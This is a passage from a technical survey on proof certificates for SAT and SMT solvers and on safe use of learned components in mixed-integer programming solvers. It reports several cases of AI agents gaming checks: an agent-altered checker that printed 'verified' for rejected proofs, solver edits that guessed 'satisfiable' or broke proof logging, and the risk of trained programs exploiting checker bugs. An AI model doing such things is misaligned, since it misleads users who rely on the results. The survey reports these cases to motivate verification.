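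The solver CaDiCaL can now write LRAT proofs directly. *Happy Ending* (2024) uses this in proving that any 30 points in the plane with no three on a line include the corners of an empty convex hexagon. CaDiCaL sent its proof straight to the verified checker cake_lpr while solving, which added little running time and avoided storing large files.

### Symmetry breaking and VeriPB

Many formulas have symmetries. If swapping x and y leaves a formula unchanged, then swapping their values in any solution gives another solution. A solver can save work by adding the constraint x ≤ y (with false as 0 and true as 1), which excludes solutions with x = 1 and y = 0 but keeps their mirror images. The constraint does not follow from the formula, so RUP cannot justify it. RAT steps can justify breaking a single symmetry, but according to *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables*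 (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2025), nobody knows whether or how DRAT can handle the remaining ones. The difficulty is that the mirror image of a solution may violate a constraint that the solver added for another symmetry.

VeriPB is a proof format and checker that works with linear inequalities instead of clauses. For example, the clause "x or not y" becomes x + (1 − y) ≥ 1. Its basic steps add inequalities, multiply them by whole numbers, or divide and round. *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022) added a rule that covers symmetries in general. The solver fixes an order on assignments, for instance by reading the values as a binary number. To add a constraint, it must supply a substitution, such as swapping x and y. It must also prove that the substitution turns every assignment that satisfies the current constraints but violates the new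 one into a strictly smaller assignment that still satisfies a core set of constraints, which includes the original formula.

The result may violate some of the constraints added earlier. If so, one can repeat the argument from a smaller assignment. There are only finitely many assignments, so the process must end at one that satisfies every constraint. The rule can therefore handle many symmetries at once.

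The first version of the method compared assignments to n variables using a single inequality with coefficients up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, which took about n² bits to write down. Anders and colleagues replaced it with a chain of small constraints on extra variables, whose length grows in proportion to n. They tested both versions on 982 SAT Competition formulas in which their tool Satsuma had found a symmetry. The new version produced proofs for all 982, and the old one produced them for 930. VeriPB checked 893 of the new proofs within its limits, and CakePB, a formally verified checker that takes simplified proofs from VeriPB, checked 799. These proofs cover only the added constraints, not the search that follows.

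VeriPB is also useful when a solver reasons about parity, meaning whether an odd or even number of variables are true. *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) reports that earlier DRAT-based methods had prohibitive overhead for parity reasoning.

### What the user still has to trust

Checkers have bugs too. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found three widely used unverified checkers that accept proofs of false statements. One of them, lrat-check, accepts the empty clause with no hints, and so certifies that (x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂) is unsatisfiable, although setting x₂ to true satisfies it. Another, drat-trim, treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads −010 as −8 instead of −10 and derives a contradiction from x₈ and "not x₁₀". An ordinary solver would rarely write such a proof, but a program trained to get its proofs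 accepted might.

A formally verified checker comes with a machine-checked proof that if it accepts a proof of unsatisfiability, the formula is unsatisfiable. The SAT Competition's *Output Format* page for 2026 lists three proof toolchains, which end in the verified checkers cake_lpr, GRAT and CakePB. The guarantee for cake_lpr extends to its machine code, because a verified compiler produced that code. Its users still have to trust the proof assistant that checked the correctness proof, the definition of "unsatisfiable" in that proof, the operating system and the hardware.

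Philipp had AI agents write new verified checkers, including one for LRAT in Rust. Its theorem is that if the checker accepts, the bytes of the input file describe a formula with no solution. This covers the parser, which turns the file into clauses, but not the Rust compiler or the few lines that print the verdict. In an early test, Philipp's agents swapped two exit commands in the checker. The altered program still passed verification, and it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected.

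A parsing error can make a proof apply to the wrong formula, because the proof concerns the formula as some program read it. Philipp gives the example of Sundance, a solver for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT), which extends SAT to formulas about numbers, data structures and the like. SMT input files can make an assumption temporarily and withdraw it later. Sundance ignored the withdrawals, so it refuted a set of assumptions that never held at the same time. A verified checker accepted the proof because it was valid, but for a different problem from the one in the file. To prevent this, the checker must read the user's own file.

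Even the clauses in the user's file are usually translated, by a person or a program, from a question about something like a circuit or a set of points. If a mistake in the translation adds two contradictory clauses, every question becomes "unsatisfiable" with a valid proof. Besides checking the solver's proof, *Happy Ending* therefore tests the simplifications applied to the clauses and confirms that the separate cases cover all possibilities.

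One can also verify the translation itself. For SMT formulas about fixed-length binary numbers, Philipp's agents proved that their translation gives an unsatisfiable set of clauses exactly when the original formula is unsatisfiable. The parser that runs before it remained unverified, and the agents' original tests missed 15 of 18 faults deliberately planted in it, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which caught all 18.

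### Solvers written by AI

Certificates matter most when nobody has read the solver's code. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, built SATLUTION, a system in which language model agents rewrite whole SAT solvers. It started from five solvers of the 2024 SAT Competition and ran for 70 rounds. In each round, one agent planned changes and another edited the code. Each new version first had to compile and pass tests on 115 small formulas. It then ran on larger formulas with known answers. The system checked every claimed solution by substituting it into the formula, and sent a DRAT proof of every "unsatisfiable" answer to an external checker. It timed only the versions that passed, using the 400 formulas of the 2024 competition, and the results guided the next round.

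The three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas from the 2025 competition, which the agents had not seen. On the same machines, the official winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. Yu and colleagues describe both as human-designed, but Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) note in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that the developers of the winner, AE-Kissat-MAB, had also used language models to improve an existing solver.

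Four versions of SATLUTION failed the tests of their answers or proofs, and eleven crashed on some formulas. In a preliminary trial of 20 rounds without written rules for the agents, seven rounds failed. In such trials, some edits made the solver stop early and guess "satisfiable", and others damaged the proof logging. No version that passed both stages gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas. That record alone would not justify trusting these versions on new formulas, but each later run can write its own proof.

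Green and colleagues had an agent write solvers from scratch, each for a single family of formulas with a common origin. They covered 189 families at an average cost of $37 per solver. For each family, they compared the agent's best solver with the best of four recent competition winners, using a score that counts running time and penalises unsolved formulas. The new solvers' scores were 12 times better on average, or five times better with checking time included. Most of the new solvers looked for the structure of the original problem. One recognised formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proved them unsatisfiable by counting rows.

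They also ran the best solver for each family on all the other families, where its assumptions might fail. Most solvers gave no answer. The checkers rejected answers in only seven of these pairings. One rejection exposed a bug in the solver, which read its input in blocks of 64 KiB and lost a minus sign that fell at the end of a block, turning a negative literal into a positive one. In the other six, correct answers were rejected because the elaborator, dpr-trim, mishandled clauses with repeated literals. That bug could not have let a false answer through, because a verified checker runs after the elaborator.

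According to the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* page, AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers now have their own awards but follow the same rules as other solvers, and the main track requires certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers.

Writing the proofs can be harder for an agent than writing the solver. Janota and Olšák (2026), in *LLM2SMT*, had a coding agent build an SMT solver without any human-written code. The solver handles equations between terms such as f(x) and f(y), where f is known only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. The agent made basic mistakes at first, such as leaving out "and" and "or" entirely. Another bug let the solver treat "true" and "false" as equal, so it wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" on some inputs. The agent repaired such bugs when it had an input that triggered them, and Janota and Olšák had it write a program that tested the solver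 on random formulas and compared its answers with those of an established solver. The finished solver handled 7,468 benchmark problems, compared with 7,500 for z3 and 7,494 for cvc5, two leading SMT solvers.

The agent also had to produce proofs of its "unsatisfiable" answers for Lean, a proof assistant. Lean accepted only 285 of about 4,170 proofs (7%), so confidence in the other answers rests on testing. Most of the other proofs failed because Lean's automatic tools could not complete a step or ran out of time. The agent also struggled to judge how much detail Lean needed. Janota and Olšák found no incorrect proofs, but they had to write a sample proof for one type of problem. SATLUTION had avoided these difficulties because the competition solvers it started from could already write proofs.

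Newer agents have done better. By November 2026, Philipp's agents had extended z3 to write a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer, and verified checkers accepted all 3,726 certificates from verifying 20 Rust programs. The agents had developed the certificate format for this kind of problem, so the success rate may be lower on other problems.

### When even the shortest proof is too long

A learned heuristic can help a solver find a proof faster, but the proof will still be long if no short one exists. The classic example is the pigeonhole principle: n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes if each hole holds at most one. As a SAT problem, it has a variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole. For each pigeon, one clause requires it to be in some hole, and further clauses forbid any two pigeons from sharing a hole. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, this gives 110 variables and 561 clauses.

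In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the length of even the shortest resolution proof of this principle grows exponentially with n. The result applies to CDCL solvers because they produce resolution proofs, as Beame and Sun point out in *29th International Conference on Theory and Applications of Satisfiability Testing (SAT 2026)*, edited by Ignatiev and Szeider (2026). Plain CDCL would therefore take exponential time on these formulas even if a network always made the best possible guess.

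This bound does not apply to stronger proof systems. With linear inequalities, adding up the requirements for the pigeons shows that at least n + 1 pigeon-hole pairs are true, and adding up those for the holes shows that at most n are. The clauses only rule out two pigeons sharing a hole, so the limit of one pigeon per hole has to be derived by rounding. For three pigeons x, y and z and one hole, adding x + y ≤ 1, x + z ≤ 1 and y + z ≤ 1 gives 2x + 2y + 2z ≤ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding down gives x + y + z ≤ 1. The whole proof has polynomial length, and VeriPB can check it. DRAT also has short proofs of the principle, because RAT steps can introduce new variables that stand for combinations of old ones, but a plain CDCL solver never introduces new variables.

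Proofs that use linear inequalities have hard cases of their own, as Pavel Pudlák proved in 1997. Whether any format can avoid hard cases altogether depends on whether NP equals coNP, the question from the first section. If the two classes differ, then for every proof format that can be checked efficiently, some unsatisfiable formulas have shortest proofs that are too long to write down.

Long proofs also occur in practice. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver on the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which is whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for n up to 7,824 but not for 7,825. A colouring of the first 7,824 numbers fits into 978 bytes, at one bit per number. The DRAT proof that none exists for 7,825 took up almost 200 terabytes. The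 researchers also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes, from which others can regenerate the full proof by repeating much of the computation.

### The cost of logging and checking

Most proofs are far smaller. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* by Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) estimates that checking a proof takes roughly as long as solving the formula, and much less time with LRAT. The organisers allow 5,000 seconds for solving and 45,000 for checking, and they count the formula as unsolved if the checker runs out of time. Solvers in the main contest of the Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) wrote more than five terabytes of proofs, of which the organisers counted 700 gigabytes as useful.

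Verified checkers can be fast. Philipp's verified Rust checker was as fast as the unverified lrat-trim on one processor core when checking large LRAT proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, and with eight threads it took 38% of lrat-trim's time. It was also about eight times as fast as cake_lpr on a set of smaller proofs, but cake_lpr offers a stronger guarantee because its users don't have to trust a compiler. These are rough figures from one laptop that was also running other jobs.

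A solver can also save time by writing proofs that take longer to check. For one family of formulas, the solver written by Green and colleagues' agent scored 917 times better than the best competition winner before checking. With checking included, its score was more than three times worse, because its proofs were quick to write but very slow to check. The score used to train or select solvers for speed should therefore include checking time.

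In parallel solvers, hundreds of processor cores exchange clauses, and a single proof file becomes a bottleneck. The research group behind the parallel solver Mallob entered a version in the 2026 competition that checks each step as it happens. *Our FLoC 2026* (SAtRes, 2026) reports that it performed significantly worse than the group's main entry, but it also used CaDiCaL instead of the faster Kissat, so checking may account for only part of the loss. The version with live checking leaves no proof that others could check later. Götz, Dörr and Schreiber, in the volume edited by Ignatiev and Szeider, describe a format, PalRUP, in which the solver's parallel processes write separate proof files and a set of small checkers tests them in parallel. They ran it on up to 3,072 cores, and it slowed the solver only a little.

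## Learned branching and pruning in mixed-integer programming

A SAT solver looks for any assignment that satisfies a formula, but many practical problems ask for the best one, such as the cheapest delivery plan. A *mixed-integer program* expresses such a problem as maximising or minimising a sum c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ subject to linear inequalities, where some of the variables must be whole numbers. Solvers for these programs also search by splitting a problem into cases, and a learned component can choose the splits as safely as in a SAT solver. But these solvers also save time by discarding whole cases, and if a learned component decides what to discard, one wrong prediction can lose the best solution. The arguments below assume exact arithmetic, although real solvers make rounding errors.

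### Bounds from the linear relaxation

As an example, take the problem of maximising 5x + 4y subject to these conditions:

- 6x + 4y ≤ 24
- x + 2y ≤ 6
- x and y are whole numbers and not negative

Dropping the requirement that x and y be whole numbers gives the *linear relaxation*, which is much easier to solve. Its best solution is x = 3 and y = 1.5, with value 21. Every solution of the original problem also satisfies the relaxation, so none can have a value above 21. The value 21 is a *dual bound*, a proved limit on how good any solution of a problem or subproblem can be.

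The bound has a short certificate. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.75 gives 4.5x + 3y ≤ 18, and multiplying the second by 0.5 gives 0.5x + y ≤ 3. The sum is 5x + 4y ≤ 21. Any nonnegative multipliers give a true bound if the coefficients in the sum are at least as large as those in the objective. For example, 1 and 0 give 5x + 4y ≤ 6x + 4y ≤ 24, which is weaker. A neural network could therefore predict the multipliers, and a bad prediction would only produce a weak bound or one that the solver rejects.

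### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* solves an optimisation problem by splitting it into cases and discarding any case whose bound shows that it cannot contain a better solution than the best one found so far. The cases form a tree. Each case is a *node*, and a case that the solver does not split further is a *leaf*.

Suppose the solver already knows the solution (4, 0), which has value 20. The relaxation sets y to 1.5, so the solver splits the problem into two cases:

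- If y ≤ 1, the relaxation gives 20.67 at (3.33, 1). Since 5x + 4y is a whole number whenever x and y are, the bound rounds down to 20.
- If y ≥ 2, the relaxation gives 18 at (2, 2).

Neither case can contain a solution better than 20, so (4, 0) is optimal.

The solver could also have split on x first, into x ≤ 3 and x ≥ 4. The case x ≥ 4 has a bound of 20. The case x ≤ 3 still contains the point (3, 1.5), so its bound remains 21 and the solver must split it on y, which gives bounds of 19 and 18. This tree has three leaves instead of two, but the optimum is the same.

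Now suppose the solver has not found (4, 0) and a learned rule discards the case y ≤ 1 because it looks unpromising. The solver then searches only y ≥ 2 and reports 18 as the optimum. The solution (2, 2) is feasible and has value 18, but a better solution exists.

### Which learned choices are safe

In a correct search, any solution better than the best known one lies in a case that is still open, so once no case is open, the best known solution is optimal. A learned component is safe if none of its possible outputs breaks this condition.

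Any choice of branching variable is safe because every integer is either at most k or at least k + 1, so the split loses no solutions. Any choice of the next open case to explore is also safe, since it affects only how soon the solver finds good solutions and improves its bounds. The search ends whatever choices are made if each integer variable has a finite range and every split narrows one of these ranges.

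Solvers also add *cutting planes*, or cuts. A cut is an inequality that every solution of the original problem satisfies but the current solution of the relaxation violates. In the example, adding one eighth of the first inequality to one quarter of the second gives x + y ≤ 4.5. Because x + y is a whole number, it is at most 4. With this cut, the relaxation's optimum is (4, 0), so the solver does not need to branch. A learned component can safely choose among cuts the solver has derived this way, because each is valid.

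A learned component can also suggest a starting solution, which the solver must test. If a network proposes (4, 1), with value 24, the solver rejects it because 6x + 4y is 28, which exceeds the limit. Without this test, the solver would discard every case and report 24, which no valid solution reaches. The solver should also compute the value itself rather than accept the network's.

The table shows what a bad output of each kind does in the example if the solver does not already know (4, 0).

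| Learned output | Bad output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variable to branch on | x, whose value is already whole | No gain in one of the two cases |
| Starting solution, tested | (4, 1) | The solver rejects it |
| Case to discard | y ≤ 1 | The solver reports 18 |
| Variable to fix permanently | y = 1 | The solver reports 19 |
| Inequality to treat as an equation | x + 2y = 6 | The solver reports 18 |
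| New cut without a proof | x + y ≤ 3 | The solver reports 15 |

### Strong branching and its imitation

Much research on learned branching starts from *strong branching*, a rule that tests each candidate variable before choosing one. It solves the relaxations of the two cases the variable would create and measures how much each case improves the bound. The usual score, given in *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching* (Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis, 2026), is the product of the two improvements, with any improvement below a tiny number such as 10⁻⁶ replaced by that number. In the example, branching on y improves the bound by 1/3 in one case and by 3 in the other, so y scores 1. Branching on x improves it by 0 and 1, so x scores only 10⁻⁶.

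Strong branching is slow because it solves two linear programs per candidate. A faster rule estimates the improvements from *pseudocosts*, which are the average improvements per unit in earlier splits on the same variable. In the example, rounding y up moved it by half a unit and improved the bound by 3, so the solver records an improvement of 6 per unit. SCIP, an open-source solver that most researchers in this field use, combines the two methods by default. It applies strong branching to a variable until it has enough records, then uses pseudocosts.

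Gasse, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict which variable strong branching would choose. They represent the problem as a graph with a vertex for each variable and each constraint, and an edge wherever a variable occurs in a constraint. The network passes information from the variables to the constraints and back, and then gives each candidate variable a probability. They used four families of problems that later studies have adopted:

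- Set covering: choose the cheapest collection of sets that together contain every element.
- Combinatorial auctions: accept the bids on bundles of items that raise the most money, without selling any item twice.
- Facility location: decide which facilities to open and which customers each one supplies, at the lowest cost.
- Independent set: find the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them.

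For each problem family, a neural network was trained on 100,000 strong branching decisions recorded on small problems. On small set covering problems, strong branching averaged 17 nodes and 17.3 seconds, SCIP's default rule averaged 54 nodes and 9.0 seconds, and the network averaged 134 nodes and 6.6 seconds. The network built the largest tree but was fastest because it made decisions quickly. On the largest set covering problems, it took 1,490 seconds, compared with 1,677 for the default rule. It did worse on medium-sized independent set problems, solving 82 of 100 within an hour, while the default rule solved all 100.

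The network's speed depends on a graphics processor. When Bayramoğlu and colleagues ran a network of this kind on medium-sized set covering problems, it took 48 seconds with a graphics processor and 125 without one, while the default took 60. They replaced the network with a formula that adds up weighted features of each variable and products of pairs of features. Training reduced many of the weights to zero, and the formula has fewer than 4% as many parameters as the network. It agreed with strong branching less often (57.8% on set covering, against 62.4% for the network), but it solved the same problems in 40 seconds without a graphics processor.

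### How much time a small error can cost

A safe branching choice can still make the search very slow. Cheng and Basu (2026), in *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*, construct problems on which strong branching needs at most 2n + 1 nodes, while a rule that imitates it needs at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, even though the imitation's scores can be made arbitrarily close to the strong-branching scores for every candidate at every node. For n = 30, strong branching needs at most 61 nodes and the imitation needs more than two billion.

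This happens because the solver uses scores only to pick the highest-scoring candidate. When two candidates have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can change the choice, and the same error can recur in every part of the tree. Cheng and Basu also prove that two rules with identical scores can produce trees of exponentially different sizes if they break ties differently. Strong branching is itself an imperfect model, since earlier work showed that its trees can be exponentially larger than the smallest possible ones.

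Choosing cuts presents similar difficulties. Cheng and Basu give instances where a natural rule, choosing the cuts that most improve the bound at the start, leads to an exponentially larger search tree than choosing the cuts that the relaxation's solution violates by the greatest distance.

These worst cases are consistent with good average results on problems that resemble the training data, but they show that high agreement with strong branching does not guarantee a fast solver. As with SAT solvers, running the default strategy alongside the learned one limits the slowdown.

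### Branching rules written by language models

In several systems from 2026, a language model writes the branching rule as a short program. In *LLM4Branch*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 a description of 91 features of a candidate variable, such as its pseudocosts and the fractional part of its value. The model wrote a Python function that scores the variable using at most ten of these features. An optimiser then adjusted the function's constants by running SCIP on four small problems, and the researchers tested the result on eight problems. The model received the scores of earlier functions and wrote new ones for 200 rounds. A complete run took six to ten hours and cost about $0.20 in model fees.

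The finished rules are readable. One contains the term 4f(1 − f), where f is the fractional part of the variable's value. This term is largest when f is 0.5, so it favours variables whose values are far from any whole number, as some hand-written rules do.

Such a function fits the choice-point design if the solver uses only its scores and prevents it from changing anything else, for example by running it in a separate process. Otherwise the language model is in effect writing part of the solver.

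Hou and colleagues selected rules by the number of nodes the solver needed, without reference to strong branching. On independent set problems, their rule agreed with strong branching on 25% of decisions, but it solved small problems in 10.9 seconds, compared with 24.5 for the default. When they selected for agreement instead, agreement rose to 39%, but solving time increased to 45.2 seconds. These results are practical evidence for the gap that Cheng and Basu describe.

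But testing every rule in the solver takes a long time. *BiFE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement with strong branching as a quick first filter, then runs only the more promising rules in the solver. Designing a rule this way took between a twentieth and a quarter of the time LLM4Branch needed. Running the rules in the solver matters because two older methods that relied on agreement alone sometimes failed badly. One produced a rule that took 447 seconds on larger auction problems, where the default took 17.

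*Evo-B&B* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write two functions together, one to choose the branching variable and one to choose the next node. It tests candidates on ten small problems per family.

The table below shows how four systems, all trained on small problems, performed on the largest problems in each study. "Default" is SCIP with its own branching rule. The studies used different hardware, time limits, SCIP versions and kinds of average, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

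| Problems | Study | Seconds, default | Seconds, learned | Nodes, default | Nodes, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | Bayramoğlu and colleagues | 1,281 | 1,196 | 89,785 | 74,019 |
| | Hou and colleagues | 983 | 953 | 75,384 | 64,480 |
| | Zhang and colleagues | 68 | 72 | 3,625 | 3,821 |
| | Chen and colleagues | 1,839 | 1,718 | 131,968 | 205,434 |
| Auctions | Bayramoğlu and colleagues | 137 | 110 | 9,110 | 10,139 |
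| | Hou and colleagues | 222 | 245 | 17,125 | 26,901 |
| | Zhang and colleagues | 17 | 12 | 767 | 1,093 |
| | Chen and colleagues | 293 | 1,011 | 32,774 | 59,289 |
| Facility location | Bayramoğlu and colleagues | 633 | 589 | 126 | 371 |
| | Hou and colleagues | 675 | 512 | 182 | 406 |
| | Zhang and colleagues | 99 | 84 | 144 | 475 |
| | Chen and colleagues | 1,188 | 419 | 248 | 721 |
| Independent set | Bayramoğlu and colleagues | 1,173 | 974 | 21,163 | 17,274 |
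| | Hou and colleagues | 2,344 | 1,512 | 65,811 | 68,607 |
| | Zhang and colleagues | 116 | 89 | 2,701 | 2,547 |

The learned rule was faster than the default in 12 of the 15 comparisons, although it visited more nodes in eight of those 12. One reason for the speedup is that the default spends much of its time on strong branching early in the search. Bayramoğlu and colleagues add that SCIP's node counts can be too low, because strong branching's trial runs do some of the search but aren't counted. Solving time is therefore the better measure.

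Chen and colleagues reported the worst result, on large auction problems. Their rule more than halved the solving time on small auction problems, from 2.2 seconds to 1.0, but on large ones it was more than three times slower than the default and left seven of 80 unsolved, while the default solved them all. Training on problems as large as those to be solved can help. When Bayramoğlu and colleagues fitted their formula to large problems, the solving time for large independent set problems fell from 974 seconds to 500.

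These gains may overstate the benefit in everyday use. Bayramoğlu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Gasse and colleagues all switched off some of SCIP's other features, such as cuts after the first node, in both versions they compared, so their default is weaker than SCIP as users normally run it.

Some of the tests used problems from practice, including mixed-integer programs that check whether a neural network misbehaves on any input in a given range. On a set of 80 such programs, the rule from LLM4Branch solved all 80, whereas the default solved 72, and it cut the average time from 66 seconds to 35. Zhang and colleagues report a similar improvement, from 23 seconds to 13.

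### Transfer to other families

Hou and colleagues also ran each rule on the other three families. The table gives solving times in seconds on small problems.

| Tested on | Rule for set covering | Rule for auctions | Rule for facility location | Rule for independent set | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set covering | 3.2 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Auctions | 1.3 | 1.1 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
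| Facility location | 58.6 | 75.5 | 30.1 | 75.2 | 42.1 |
| Independent set | 21.9 | 20.9 | 69.9 | 10.9 | 24.5 |

Each rule was the fastest on the family it was designed for. When applied to other families, the rules beat the default in six of twelve cases, mostly by a small margin, and no rule designed for another family beat it on facility location. A user with a new kind of problem therefore has to repeat the design process or keep the default. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for their rules, which they also design separately for each family.

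### Proposing solutions with Neural Diving

A solver that branches well still needs good solutions, because it can discard a case only by comparing its bound with the best solution found so far. Nair, Bartunov and colleagues (2020), in *Solving Mixed Integer Programs Using Neural Networks*, trained a network to propose them, a method they call Neural Diving. The network learns from known solutions to give better ones a higher probability. *FMIP* (2025) sets out the steps for a new problem:

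1. Choose a subset of the variables and sample values for them from the network's predictions. Repeat this to get several partial assignments.
2. Fix the chosen variables at these values, which leaves a smaller problem for each partial assignment.
3. Solve the smaller problems in parallel with an ordinary solver.
4. Keep the best solution found.

In the small example, the network might fix y at 1. The best remaining solution is then (3, 1), with value 19. This solution is valid for the original problem, so the solver can safely use it to discard any case with a bound of 19 or less. It is not optimal, and solving the smaller problem doesn't show how much better the optimum could be. The solver needs the dual bound of the full problem for that. The relaxation gives a bound of 21, so (3, 1) is at most 2 below the optimum. This difference between the bound and the solution's value is called the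 *gap*.

Nair and colleagues trained two networks to reduce the gap between the best solution found and the proven bound. Neural Diving supplied good solutions, and Neural Branching imitated strong branching to improve the bound. The researchers compared the combination with a version of SCIP tuned for each dataset. On three of the five datasets with the largest problems, the combination reached a gap 1.5, 2 and 10,000 times smaller than SCIP's. On the fourth it reached a 10% gap five times faster, and on the fifth it matched SCIP. Two of the five datasets came from Google's own operations. The bound is valid whenever the user stops the search, because neither network can discard a case.

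### Learned pruning

In *Learning to Search in Branch-and-Bound Algorithms* (2014), He, Daumé and Eisner let a learned model discard cases. Using problems with known optimal solutions, they trained two models to imitate an ideal search, which would expand only the nodes whose case contains the optimal solution. One model ranks the open nodes, and the other determines whether to expand or discard the next one. After each round of training, they ran the models on more problems, recorded what the ideal search would have done in the situations that arose, and trained again.

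They deliberately gave up the proof of optimality to find good solutions sooner, and state that their method "bears the risk of missing the optimal solution". If the model has probability ε of discarding the node that contains the optimum at each level of the tree, it first makes this mistake at an average depth of 1/ε. With an error rate of 1%, the probability that the model keeps the optimum through 50 levels is only about 60%.

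The table shows the learned method's speed-up over a complete run of SCIP and how far its solutions fell short of the optimum. The last column gives SCIP's shortfall when it had to stop after the same time as the learned method.

| Problems | Speed-up | Shortfall, learned pruning | Shortfall, SCIP stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIK (knapsack constraints) | 4.7 times | 0.004% | 0.30% |
| Regions (auctions) | 2.3 times | 0.72% | 0.68% |
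| Hybrid (auctions) | 1.2 times | 0.00% | 0.08% |
| CORLAT (wildlife corridors) | 1.6 times | 8.99% | 6.67% |

The speed-ups come from comparing unequal tasks, since a complete run of SCIP also proves that its solution is optimal. A comparison with SCIP stopped early is fairer, and in it learned pruning found better solutions on two of the four problem sets. On the other two, SCIP's solutions were slightly better on average, although it found none for some CORLAT problems. An interrupted solver also still has a valid bound, as long as it has a proof for every case it discarded.

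A solver can use such a model safely in two ways. One is to discard a case only after computing a bound that rules it out, so the model only suggests which cases to examine. The other is to move the case to the end of the queue instead of deleting it, so the model affects only the order of the search. Either way, the solver can still find a good solution early, but it must do the remaining work before calling the solution optimal.

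### Fixed variables and unproved cuts

Permanently fixing a variable is a form of pruning, because it discards every solution in which the variable has a different value. *Apollo-MILP* (2025) reduces the risk of discarding the optimum by fixing only variables for which the network's prediction matches a reference solution. Its theorems show that this makes the fixed values more accurate, and that the reduced problem has a solution whenever the restricted problem of an earlier method has one. They do not guarantee that the reduced problem keeps the optimum. *Constraint Matters* (2025) instead narrows the search by turning inequalities into equations when a network predicts that they hold with equality at the optimum. In the small example, this works for 6x + 4y ≤ 24, which the optimum (4, 0) satisfies with equality, but turning x + 2y ≤ 6 into an equation excludes the optimum.

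*A relax-fix-and-exclude algorithm for an MINLP problem with multilinear interpolations* (2025) shows how to fix variables without losing the guarantee. The algorithm fixes some variables according to the solution of a relaxation and solves that part of the problem completely. It then excludes this part from the relaxation and computes a bound for everything else. It can stop if the best solution found so far is at least as good as that bound. In the small example, fixing y at 1 gives the solution (3, 1) with value 19. The bound is 20 for y = 0 and 18 for y ≥ 2. Only y = 0 might contain a better solution, so the solver searches it and finds (4, 0). A neural network could choose the values to fix just as safely, because the bound covers everything outside the fixed part.

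A new cut is harder to assess, since it must be valid for every solution and often for a whole family of problems. In EvoCut, a language model writes inequalities meant to speed up the solver. According to *FLARE* (2026), the system accepts an inequality if it leaves the optimal value unchanged on a small set of test problems. This is weak evidence that the inequality is valid for other problems. An inequality that removes too many solutions may even make the solver faster, so selecting for speed does not filter it out.

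FLARE uses a language model to write formal proofs that such changes to a problem are valid. It failed to find proofs for five of EvoCut's 43 inequalities, and its developers then confirmed by hand that all five were invalid as cuts. The five concern finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities and tiling with rectangles. An invalid cut can still preserve the optimum. In the small example, x + 2y ≤ 5 removes the valid solution (2, 2) but keeps (4, 0). But in the tiling problem, the invalid inequalities changed the set of optimal solutions.

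A language model can avoid this risk by supplying a proof with each cut. For x + y ≤ 4, the proof consists of the multipliers 1/8 and 1/4. The solver multiplies the two inequalities by these numbers, adds them, rounds down the right-hand side and accepts the cut only if the result matches it.

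## Rounding errors in numerical solvers and neural network verifiers

The guarantees in the previous section assume exact arithmetic, but nearly all integer programming solvers compute with *floating-point numbers*, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The most common format, double precision, keeps about 16. Near 10¹⁶, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 back to 10¹⁶. Then (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A soundness proof that treats these expressions as equal does not apply to a program that computes this way, so the program can certify a false result even if its code matches the proof.

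### Tolerances

Constraints rarely hold exactly because of rounding, so solvers accept small violations. Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, by default allows constraints to be violated by up to 10⁻⁶ and integer variables to differ from the nearest whole number by up to 10⁻⁵, according to its documentation, *Tolerances and User-Scaling*.

Suppose y is 1 if a company builds a factory and 0 if it does not, and x is the factory's output. The constraint x ≤ 1,000,000·y, which Gurobi uses as an example, is meant to prevent production without a factory. But at Gurobi's default tolerance, the solver accepts y = 0.00001 as zero, which lets x reach 10. If the factory costs 5 million, the solver counts only 50 of that cost. Replacing 1,000,000 with the factory's real capacity reduces the problem. With a capacity of 500, the same error in y allows an output of only 0.005.

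Solvers can also fail on problems whose coefficients are all small. Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina constructed one with 20 integer variables and no coefficient larger than 17 in absolute value. Its only solution sets the variables alternately to 1 and 2, but seven of them have an upper bound of a million. GAMS's *Rounding Problems in MIPs* reports that many solvers failed on this problem and that the large upper bounds are the cause. Such errors have also reached the research literature. *A Hybrid Branch-and-Bound Approach for Exact Rational Mixed-Integer Programming* describes a problem from the public collection MIPLIB that researchers believed had no solution, because the solver CPLEX had reported none. CPLEX quickly found a solution when its *presolving* (the simplifications it makes before the search) was switched off.

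### Which decisions rounding can spoil

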